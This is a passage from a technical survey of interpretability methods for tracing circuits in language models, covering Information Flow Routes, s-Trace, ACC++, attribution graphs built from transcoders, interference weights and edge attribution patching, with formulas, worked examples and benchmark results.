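importance(z_j, y) = proximity(z_j, y) / Σ_k proximity(z_k, y),

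where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The formula is easiest to understand one coordinate at a time. A term earns credit where it points the same way as the sum, up to the sum's own size. Any overshoot counts against it, and where it points the opposite way, its whole size counts against it. If the total is negative, the term scores zero.

The search starts from the final state at the last position and computes the importance of every incoming edge. It keeps the edges above a threshold τ, then repeats this at the states they come from until no new edge passes. With τ at 0.03 or 0.04, the routes for GPT-2 small consisted largely of heads that earlier researchers found by patching. A batch of 50 indirect-object prompts took 5 seconds, compared with the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC.

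At that speed, researchers can study ordinary text as well as designed tasks. Ferrando and Voita recorded importances in Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from the web. Heads that attend to the previous token, or that join the pieces of a split word, were important in general. Other heads were active mainly on particular material, such as code.

A single threshold favours MLPs because an MLP's output is one vector, while attention contributes a separate vector for every head and position. In a model with 32 heads, the state at position 100 has 3,201 incoming terms after attention, so their average importance is about 0.03%. An attention edge must have about 32 times that importance to pass even a 1% threshold. Ferrando and Voita acknowledge the imbalance and suggest separate thresholds for the two kinds of edge, but do not try them.

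### Spending a fixed number of edges

A threshold also gives no control over the size of the result. Kervadec and colleagues fix the size instead. Their method, s-Trace, takes a budget of s edges and scores each edge by the length of its vector, relative to all the vectors entering the same node:

I(e) = ‖v_e‖₁ / Σ_(e′→v) ‖v_e′‖₁.

It then runs a best-first search:

1. Start the trace with the final state at the last position, and put all its incoming edges in a queue.
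2. Take the highest-scoring edge from the queue, whichever node it enters, and add it to the trace.
3. If the edge comes from a node that is not yet in the trace, add that node and put its incoming edges in the queue.
4. Stop when the trace has s edges.

The edges in the queue are the search's frontier. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) had already used the same greedy step to build circuits from edge scores. It ranks edges by absolute score so that the circuit can also include parts that lower the model's performance. Every node the search adds has a path to the output but may have no inputs within the circuit.

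They liken the procedure to a maximising version of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths. The comparison is loose, because Dijkstra's algorithm ranks a node by the total length of the route to it, while the greedy search uses only the newest edge's score. The difference matters when each score is a share of one node's input, as in s-Trace.

Suppose an output O receives input from a, b and c, which in turn receive input from d, e, f and g:

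| Edge | Local score | Score multiplied along the path |
|---|---|---|
| O–a | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| O–b | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| O–c | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| a–d | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| a–e | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| b–e | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| b–f | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| c–g | 1.0 | 0.20 |

With a budget of four edges, a search on local scores picks O–a first. That puts a–d and a–e on the frontier, and both outrank O–b, so the search picks O–a, a–d, a–e and O–b. A search on the multiplied scores picks O–a, a–d, O–b and b–e. Neither search scores c–g, because neither reaches c.

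The multiplied score of a complete path is the share of the output that arrives along it. The local search accounts for 50% of the output, and the other search accounts for 57%. The local search's fourth edge contributes nothing, because b has no input in the resulting circuit. The local search also leaves out the stronger route from node e, which supplies 47% of the output in total, more than any other input.

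Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adapted Information Flow Routes for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They could not simply take the highest-scoring edges in the whole graph, because the scores into each node add up to 1, so they had to search greedily from the output. That helps, but the search still ranks edges into different nodes against each other, so an edge that supplies 60% of a minor node outranks one that supplies 30% of the output.

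Multiplying along the path shrinks the product at each step down, so a small budget can go mostly to the top layers. A model with 32 layers has 64 steps from output to input. Even if the previous state made up 90% of the sum at every step, the product at the bottom would be about 0.1%.

### How much of the graph a prediction needs

Kervadec and colleagues applied s-Trace to ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages averaging 40 words. They extracted traces at 26 sizes, from 0.001% to 80% of the edges. To test a trace, they set every edge outside it to zero and measured the total variation distance between the resulting prediction and the full model's. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens, so it is 0 when the predictions agree and 1 when they have no overlap.

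The error was high for traces with less than 0.01% of the edges and fell steeply between 0.01% and 1%. About 0.1% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely token, and about 1% recovered 40 to 60% of the probability mass. Beyond that, each further gain in probability mass multiplied the number of edges required, and recovering more than 60% took roughly ten times as many edges.

In the 100-token graph of 5 million edges described earlier, 0.1% is still about 5,000 edges. These edges have to account for the whole prediction, not just one contrast. The figures are upper bounds because a better way of choosing edges could reach the same accuracy with fewer.

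Attention edges make up over 99% of the graph but about half of a trace at the 0.1% size. In Qwen3-14B, about 80% of the edges at that size came from the early and early-middle layers, while larger traces drew more on later ones. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that a small early core makes a rough prediction and that later layers refine it. The scoring may contribute to this pattern because the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it. An update of a given length is then a smaller share of the total in a later layer and gets a lower score.

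They compared s-Trace with a search that follows the same procedure but scores edges at random. Because random choices would select almost nothing but attention edges, this baseline takes residual and MLP edges first whenever they are available. s-Trace had a lower error at every size, but at small sizes the baseline has hardly any attention edges and therefore little access to earlier words. In the 100-token graph, residual and MLP edges make up only 0.19% of the total, so a baseline trace smaller than that consists almost entirely of them. The comparison therefore shows that a good trace needs some attention edges, but it is weaker evidence that s-Trace picks the right ones.

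They also ran the reverse test, setting the edges in the trace to zero and keeping the rest, except that they left all residual edges in place because cutting those would break the model. Removing a trace smaller than 0.01% of the graph did little damage, but with larger traces the error quickly became very high. This may be because the model needs something in these edges, or because s-Trace selects the largest vectors, and deleting thousands of them at once can put later layers into states that never occur in normal use. Deleting equally large vectors from outside the trace would help separate the two explanations.

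Although s-Trace avoids intervening on edges and expanding most nodes, in practice it still scores every edge. Scoring a passage takes only one forward pass, but that pass is slow because the program measures the vector on every edge before the search begins. On a 13-billion-parameter model, the pass took 78 seconds per passage, and the search took another 30 seconds for all 26 sizes.

### Where backward tracing goes wrong

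In the small example, c–g carries as much of the output as a–e, but the search misses it because the edge O–c is weak. In a real model, the search could miss a whole mechanism that lies behind one weak edge, or behind many weak edges that matter only in combination. A larger budget postpones the problem. In the example, the local search would add c with its sixth edge and c–g with its seventh.

One remedy is to choose all the edges at once. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) treats selection as an integer linear program, which finds the set of edges with the highest total score within a budget. Every selected node must have a selected incoming edge, unless it is the input, and a selected outgoing edge, unless it is the output. In early experiments on models of up to 2 billion parameters, the program found much higher totals than greedy search, but the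 circuits were not significantly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the edge scores are the limiting factor. The method also scales poorly with the number of edges.

The small example shows how this can happen. Under the same rules, the best four edges by local score are O–b, b–e, O–c and c–g, which total 2.4. They reach c but leave out a, the largest input, and account for only 47% of the output, less than the greedy search achieved. Nikankin and colleagues used gradient scores, which estimate each edge's effect on the final output and so can be compared across nodes. Their program would avoid this mistake, but it would still optimise the scores with whatever errors they contain.

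Keeping the circuit connected seems to help. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used the same gradient scores to build circuits for the indirect-object task in two ways, by taking the highest-scoring edges anywhere in the graph and by running a greedy search that preserves connections. The connected circuits recovered more of the task performance with both scoring methods it compared.

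Vectors that cancel cause a different kind of error. Suppose a node receives (10, 0), (−9, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). By length, their shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. If s-Trace could keep only one edge, it would keep (10, 0), which is far from the sum. If it could keep two, it would keep the pair that nearly cancels, which adds up to (1, 0) and misses the second component of the sum. The proximity score gives both large vectors zero and all the importance to (0, 1), which misses the first component.

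Cancellation also occurs in real models, where some layers remove features that earlier layers wrote. A component that only erases part of the stream points against what remains, so its proximity is always zero. Information Flow Routes would leave out the erasure and could keep the feature the model had removed.

Kervadec and colleagues compared several scores and found that those based on length gave lower errors than proximity or the angle between vectors. Their version of proximity differed slightly from the original, which sets negative values to zero. They raised all the values until the lowest was zero, which gives nearly every edge a positive score.

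A more basic limitation is that a vector can contribute most of a state without influencing the answer, if the later components that read the state ignore the vector's direction. Mueller and colleagues, who call Information Flow Routes a non-causal method, tested circuits of many sizes by patching everything outside them. They measured how far each circuit's share of the model's task performance was from 1, so lower scores are better. On arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, Information Flow Routes scored 0.22, against 0.75 for random circuits. On the indirect-object task, it did worse than random circuits both in the same model, where it scored 0.83 against their 0.74, and in Gemma-2 2B. The best gradient methods scored 0.01 or lower on both Llama tasks.

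The comparison somewhat disadvantages the original method, because the benchmark connects each component to all later ones, whereas Ferrando and Voita connect only successive states. The benchmark also judges circuits by a contrast between two prompts, which Information Flow Routes does not use. Even so, the method scored worse than chance on the field's most studied task, which is a good reason not to treat a trace as a causal circuit until someone has intervened on it.

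### Why a head attends where it does

Information Flow Routes and s-Trace also take the attention weights as given. On the prompt about Mary and John, a trace can show that a name mover head copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but it does not show why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John", which is the difficult part of the task.

The model computes that choice from the states at two positions. Before the softmax turns scores into weights, the score that a head at position d gives to position s is

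A′_ds = x_dᵀ Ω x_s,  with Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Each state is a sum of earlier outputs, so the score splits exactly into contributions from earlier components. The difficulty is that most earlier heads write at least a little into the directions that this head reads, and a trace that includes them all is unreadable.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, reduce the noise with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix as

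Ω = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

Each term compares one direction at position d with one direction at position s. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms, but a few large positive ones usually account for the score of any given pair of tokens. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. This typically leaves 20 or fewer, often only two or three. A head that attends to the previous token mainly used one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, as one would expect if it has to compare whole tokens.

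They then measure how much each earlier head wrote along the remaining directions and keep the smallest set of heads that supplies 70% of the total. They repeat the procedure from any of these heads that places more than half of its attention on a single token. They traced 256 indirect-object prompts, starting from three name mover heads. After they kept only the most frequent edges, 52% of the remaining heads belonged to the circuit previously found by hand, and these made up 69% of that circuit's heads.

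Franco and Crovella also tested the edges by intervention. Subtracting the signal on one edge typically changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1%, but lowered the model's score on the task in almost every case they tested. Adding the signal a second time raised the score. There were exceptions, and later components sometimes compensated for the change. The traces covered only attention heads, not MLPs.

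Franco and Crovella (2025) turned the idea into a method called ACC in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. ACC looks for a small set of components and directions without which the head would not have attended to the token. It chooses the components and the directions separately, and approximates the softmax with a linear formula. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) changes both of these steps in a successor, ACC++.

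ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the logit of interest. For each attention head in the trace and each pair of tokens that it connects, it

1. splits the state at position d into the outputs of all earlier components,
2. projects every output onto every direction u_k, so that each combination of component and direction becomes a candidate signal,
3. estimates each candidate's effect on the attention weight from averaged gradients, and
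4. removes the candidates in order of effect, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

It does the same at position s with the directions v_k. The removed candidates become edges in the circuit, and the search continues from the heads that wrote them. Recomputing the actual weight matters because the softmax depends on relative scores, so a signal that raises every token's score equally doesn't change where the head attends. Because the removals accumulate, the search can find both signals when either alone would sustain the attention.

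The circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. On the indirect-object task, the average fell from 7,086 edges to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. Both methods have a similar requirement, that removing the selected signals stops the head from attending. Because this doesn't test the model's answer, Franco and colleagues checked that separately by removing subsets of the signals, which often had a measurable effect on the task.

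ACC++ can also distinguish mechanisms that use the same heads. In GPT-2 small, one name mover head receives different signals depending on the order of the names. When the right answer is the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right answer is the first name, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A circuit that listed only components would not show this difference. The descriptions are less reliable. For 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a judge model did better than chance at matching the description to the text that activates the signal.

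ACC++ traced how Gemma-2 2B arrives at "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at the last word, "is", which causes a head in layer 18 to attend to "Dallas" and carry "Austin" to the end of the prompt. A trace based only on the size of contributions could include that head but would not explain why it attended to "Dallas". ACC++ does not explain what made the MLP write the signal, because it follows the inputs of attention heads and stops at MLPs.

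## Building attribution graphs from learned features

An attribution graph covers the MLPs, which ACC++ leaves out. It traces a prediction back through them feature by feature and takes the attention weights as given. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* presented the method in March 2025. One of its example prompts names an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model continues with "DAG". The graph for this prompt should show how the model gets from the words in the name to those letters.

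### A local replacement model

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Its imitation of the MLPs is too rough to study on its own, since errors in early layers compound in later ones. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which applies to a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its internal values and make these changes:

1. They replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
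2. At each layer and position, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction. Each of these constant vectors becomes an error node in the graph.
3. They freeze the attention weights at their recorded values. They also freeze the divisors in normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream by a measure of its size before a layer reads it.

On this prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses. A worse transcoder would have larger error nodes, but the outputs would still match, so the match is not evidence of the transcoder's quality. It also doesn't show that the two models reach the output in the same way. The researchers compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

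The changes make the direct effect of one feature on another's input linear. An active feature adds its output vector to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. Attention may carry that vector to another position, but frozen attention weights make this multiplication by a fixed matrix, and normalisation divides the vector by a fixed number. The original model's MLPs would also transform the vector along the way, depending on everything else in the stream, but the local model represents their outputs as features and error vectors with their own nodes, so effects that pass through them appear as separate edges. Doubling a feature's activation therefore doubles its direct contribution to the input of every later feature. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold inside each feature, which sets the feature to zero if its total input is too low.

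### One backward pass per node

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t), the virtual weight, is the amount that one unit of s adds to the input of t. For features of a cross-layer transcoder,

w_(s→t) = Σ_(ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t) (W_dec,s^(ℓ_s→ℓ))ᵀ J_(ℓ→t) W_enc,t.

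Here W_dec,s^(ℓ_s→ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and W_enc,t is the vector with which t reads the residual stream. J_(ℓ→t) is the fixed linear map from where s writes to where t reads, summed over every path through the attention heads and the residual stream.

The program can compute edge weights without writing out J. It backpropagates the target's reading vector through the model, blocking gradients at the MLP outputs, the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. This gives a vector g at every earlier layer and position, which measures how much the target's input would change if the residual stream changed there. The dot product of g and a source's output vector is the virtual weight. If the virtual weight is 0.5 and the source's activation is 3, the edge weight is 1.5.

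One backward pass gives the weight of every edge into the target, and these weights add up to the target's input before the threshold, apart from constant terms. A graph with n features therefore needs about n passes, whereas intervening on every pair would take about n²/2. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that implements the method. They contrast its exact edge weights with earlier gradient estimates for feature circuits, which were fast but less accurate. However, the weights are exact only for the local replacement model, because in the original model changing a feature can also change where later heads attend.

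### Influence through every path

A direct edge to the output can understate a feature's importance, because most of its effect may pass through other features. To count these indirect effects, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same node. If M_(ts) is the resulting share of t's input that comes from s, then M² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, M³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence of every node on every other is

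B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I.

The graph has no loops, so the sum is finite. If several next tokens are likely, the program averages a node's influence on each one, weighted by that token's probability.

Take a token T, a feature F and an output O, with edges of weight 4 from T to F, −1 from T to O and 3 from F to O. F gets all its input from T, while O gets a quarter from T and three quarters from F:

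| | From T | From F | From O |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, into F | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M, into O | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| M², into O | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| B, into O | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

T has an influence of 1 on the output, of which 0.75 passes through F. T's direct edge lowers the output's score, but influence ignores signs and measures only how much a node is involved. Unlike the greedy search on local scores, influence also adds separate routes together. In the earlier example with nodes a to g, it gives e its full 47% by adding the routes through a and b.

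Suppose an error node now supplies 40% of F's input. T's influence falls to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, and the error node has the other 0.30. *Circuit Tracing* calls the tokens' share of influence the replacement score. A second measure, the completeness score, averages the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Transcoders trained separately for each layer had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Their paths have more steps, and part of a path can end in an error at each one. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. If each step kept 80% of the influence in the first case and 78% in the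 second, about 60% and 40% would reach the tokens, close to the measured replacement scores.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers therefore prune the graph in two steps:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together hold 80% of the total.
2. Recompute the influences on the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together hold 98% of the total.

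This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The threshold can make a large difference, as the graphs for another acronym prompt show:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

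The 20% is the loss of completeness when the pruned nodes are counted as errors. The researchers did not obtain it by running the pruned graph as a model. A signal that passes through five features in a row is counted five times in the total influence, so the 80% threshold doesn't mean that the remaining nodes produce 80% of the output.

### How the model writes "DAG"

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes that people have to interpret. The researchers label the features by looking at texts that activate them and at the tokens they promote, then group related features by hand into supernodes. On the acronym prompt, for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial letter matters here, and all three feed the same later features, so they form one supernode.

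After grouping, the graph has three main paths, one each for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place. These lead to a group for saying "DAG", which raises the score of that token. Some of the letter features feed an intermediate group for answers that begin with "DA". The word features also have direct edges to the output, which represent effects that attention carries there without passing through another MLP. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym, or in one that starts with N. Reversing the activations for one word weakened the features for its letter, as expected from the graph.

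The diagram of these paths is simpler than the pruned graph because it includes only the groups the researchers found most interesting. They chose not to measure how much of the output these groups account for, because such selections often omit features that are necessary but uninformative.

The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The prompt already includes its initial, so the model has to begin with the next word. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph treats as given.

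### Stopping before the graph is complete

Pruning makes a graph easier to read but does not reduce the computation needed to trace it, because the program has to compute the edges before it can prune them. That computation grows with the number of active features, which grows with the length of the prompt. With 235 active features per token, the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would need about 235,000 backward passes, and its table of edges would have about 55 billion entries.

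For longer prompts, the appendix to *Circuit Tracing* describes an adaptive version, and this is where the search becomes partial:

1. Compute the edges into the output nodes.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, counting features without known inputs as errors.
3. Take the k most influential of these features and compute the edges into them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has expanded a chosen number of nodes.

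The influence estimates change as the search expands more nodes. In the earlier example, expanding a gives e an influence of 0.20, and expanding b raises it to 0.47. But the estimates omit routes through unexpanded nodes, so this version can still miss a mechanism behind many weak edges. Counting unexpanded features as errors at least makes this omission show up in the graph's scores, which fall when the limit is tight.

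The circuit-tracer library also lets users limit the number of nodes it traces back from. Hanna and colleagues added this option because long prompts slow the tracing and make the table of edges too large. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the package page for one build of the library, lists a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. At the density of Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder, a prompt would reach that limit after about 32 tokens. The page does not include how the library chooses the nodes or whether it counts the remaining features as errors, so comparing error shares between graphs requires checking the code first.

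The library made the method usable on open models. In their 2025 paper, Hanna and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the package page now lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion. On Gemma-2 2B, Hanna and colleagues reproduced the two-step answer to the Dallas question, with features for Texas as the step between Dallas and Austin. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen also mention a separate implementation by the research group EleutherAI.

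### The same search in an image model

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) document every stage of a limited search in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into a picture in four steps. In the part of the model they analyse, text and image have separate streams that exchange information through attention. They trained a transcoder for each stream in the first 16 layers. Each graph explains one feature, such as one for red areas, at one position and one step, rather than the whole picture.

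The image stream has 1,024 positions, so tracing every feature is out of the question. By their estimate, a target in a late layer would typically need some 10,000 backward passes even before the search followed its sources any further back. They allow 1,000 passes, which takes about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU. The search expands up to 50 features at a time, choosing those with the highest score

σ(v) = Σ_u |A_(v→u)| · reach(u).

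The sum runs over the nodes u that the search has already expanded, and reach(u) is the influence of u on the target through those nodes, with reach set to 1 for the target. The score uses the size of the edge from v to u rather than its share of u's input, so it favours features that feed nodes with large inputs. If two nodes have the same reach and total inputs of 100 and 10, an edge that supplies 20% of the first node's input (20) ranks above an edge that supplies 90% of the second's (9).

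After the last pass, the program folds the unexpanded features into truncation-error nodes, one for each layer, stream and position. These are separate from the transcoders' own errors, so a researcher can tell whether a graph needs a larger budget or better transcoders. The program then merges the copies of a feature at different positions into one node, which makes image graphs about 12 times smaller. If it merged them before the search, a feature whose contributions cancel across positions might never enter the graph.

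To choose the budget, Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 30 targets with 500 and with 1,500 passes, then compared the influences in each graph with the effects of switching features off in the original model. Tripling the budget raised the rank correlation only from 0.658 to 0.691, while the number of nodes after pruning rose from 317 to 652. They conclude that larger budgets bring little benefit. But the test only switches off features that are already in the graph, so it measures the accuracy of the graph's connections and cannot detect important features that the search never reached.

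The graphs account for text features much better than for image features. Across 86 targets, feature nodes supplied 84% of the input to text targets, excluding constant terms, but only 46% to image targets. Errors of both kinds supplied another 30% of the input to image targets, and most of the rest came from the model's initial input or fell below the thresholds.

They also tested whether choosing features from a graph works better than using a simpler rule. FLUX tends to draw some objects in their usual colour, even when the prompt asks for another, as in "a white stop sign". Over eight such prompts with 30 images each, it used the requested colour 36.2% of the time. Suppressing the feature for red raised this to 56.2%. Suppressing three more features from its graph raised it to 82.1%, compared with 76.7% for three features that are often active alongside the red feature, but this difference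 is not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph features destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, against 21.7% for the other three, so the benefit of tracing here was mainly a more precise edit.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is how the model computes its attention weights, which the graph treats as fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" with an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" preceded it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options, but does not show how the model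 identified 1945 as the right year.

Attention scores can be split between features in the same way that earlier methods split them between components. If the states at positions d and s are sums of feature vectors, x_d = Σ_i a_i u_i and x_s = Σ_j b_j v_j, then a head's score is

A′_ds = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ Ω v_j).

Each term belongs to a pair of features. In the example, the term should be large when a feature that marks the current word as "Aunt" is paired with one that marks "Sally" as the word after "Aunt". If 100 features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. The researchers also suspect that models spread some attention behaviour over several heads, in which case studying one head at a time could mislead.

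In July 2025, the Transformer Circuits Thread published a method that explains attention patterns through such interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. This fills the gap in the original method but gives a search many more connections to rank. The circuit-tracer library did not yet trace attention patterns when Hanna and colleagues described it that November.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The researchers note that such text is unlike most of a transcoder's training data. This is a drawback for safety research, which often focuses on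 unusual prompts.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. When the model invents an answer, part of the explanation may be that something switched off the features for being unable to answer, but a graph of active features does not include them. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown one, "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

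The same mathematics works for a chosen inactive feature. Mazur and colleagues trace the feature's input before the threshold, which they can split into contributions even when the feature itself is zero. In the graph of a cat feature, they found a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. On dog prompts, reversing this text feature alone never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one in 1 of 36 images. Doing both turned the dog into a cat 36.1% of the time. The tests used different intervention strengths, so they do not isolate the effect of the text feature. Choosing which of millions of inactive features to trace remains an open problem.

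### Connections across prompts

An attribution graph describes one prompt. It would be more useful to know how features interact in general, and part of the virtual weight seems to offer this. When a feature's output reaches a later feature along the residual stream, without passing through attention, the virtual weight depends only on the trained vectors:

V_st = (Σ_(ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t) W_dec,s^(ℓ_s→ℓ)) · W_enc,t.

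One can compute V_st for any two features without choosing a prompt. But millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has some connection. The connection can be strong even between two features that are never active together. Irrelevant or harmful connections like these are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. On a single prompt, a connection from an inactive feature has a weight of zero and disappears.

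*Circuit Tracing* tried two ways of removing the interference, one of which was to study a narrow task. For sums of two numbers below 100, it kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible prompts, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 feed into features for results that end in 5.

The other was to multiply V_st by E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t], which is the source's average activation weighted by the target's activation. This brought up many more interpretable connections, but it underrates inhibitory ones. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so their connection gets a low score.

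Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. On "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight can only make predictions worse, but the model still works because its other parts outweigh its effect.

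To find the weights that matter, they estimate how much each one changes the model's predictions. If a is the vector of changes that a weight makes to the logits, and p the output probabilities, its effectiveness is

½ E[Var_p(a)],

which approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. A large push on an implausible token hardly counts. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 gives an effectiveness of about 0.0002, while adding 0.5 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 gives 0.026. They also measure whether removing a weight raises or lowers the loss, which tells them whether the weight was helpful.

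The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its function. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes, although for some features the largest weights were the useful ones. Effectiveness was a better guide, and the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

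Even then, about 50 million weights remain, 17 times the original model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would change this much, because nearly half the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Their most favourable estimate is that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit. That is still 8 million connections for a one-layer model, and the estimate leaves out how removing many weights at once might change the effects of the others. They think a sparse description would need different units, such as groups of tokens by language or part of speech.

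## Scoring candidates cheaply before searching among them

The edge weights of an attribution graph are exact only for the local replacement model. To find out reliably what an edge does in the original model, researchers have to patch it and run the model again. They can use less compute by first estimating the result of patching each candidate. They can then build a circuit directly from the candidates with the highest scores, or patch only the ones that look promising.

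### Three passes for all edges

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, predicts the effect of activation patching from a gradient. If a component has the activation n on the clean prompt and n′ on the corrupted one, patching it should change the loss L by about

(n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n,

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation. It assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate however far the activation moves.

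Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. The score of an edge from component u to component v is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L,

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the gradient with respect to the input of v. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the outputs again.
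3. Backpropagate the loss through the clean run once and store the gradient at every component's input.
4. For each edge, take the dot product of the change in u's output and the gradient at v's input.

One backward pass is enough because the first factor in each edge's score depends only on u and the second only on v. The graph of GPT-2 small has 157 outputs and 445 inputs, so 602 vectors at each token position are enough to compute the scores of all 32,491 edges. ACDC would need a separate run for each edge.

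EAP scores every edge using corrupted activations from a real run, but it never inserts those activations into the clean run. Each score is a prediction of what patching would do, and it can be wrong.

The dot products for the Llama-7B graph, which has 1.59 million edges and vectors of 4,096 numbers, also require about 6.5 billion multiplications per token, roughly as many as a forward pass. If every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B were a node, there would be about 100 billion pairs to score, and the dot products would take far longer than the three passes.

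### When the slope is zero

The prediction fails where the output has stopped responding to small changes. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), and patching changes a from 3 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true change is −1. But the slope at a = 3 is zero, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and the component wrongly looks irrelevant.

Integrated gradients, a technique that researchers developed to measure the importance of a model's inputs, average the slope over the whole path between the two values. Here the slope is 1 up to a = 1 and 0 above it, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is exact. In practice, a program can only sample the path at a few points, and the result depends on which ones:

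| Where the slope is measured | Slopes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a = 3 only (plain attribution patching) | 0 | 0 |
| Both ends, 0 and 3 | 1, 0 | −1.5 |
| Five midpoints: 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1, 2.7 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1.2 |
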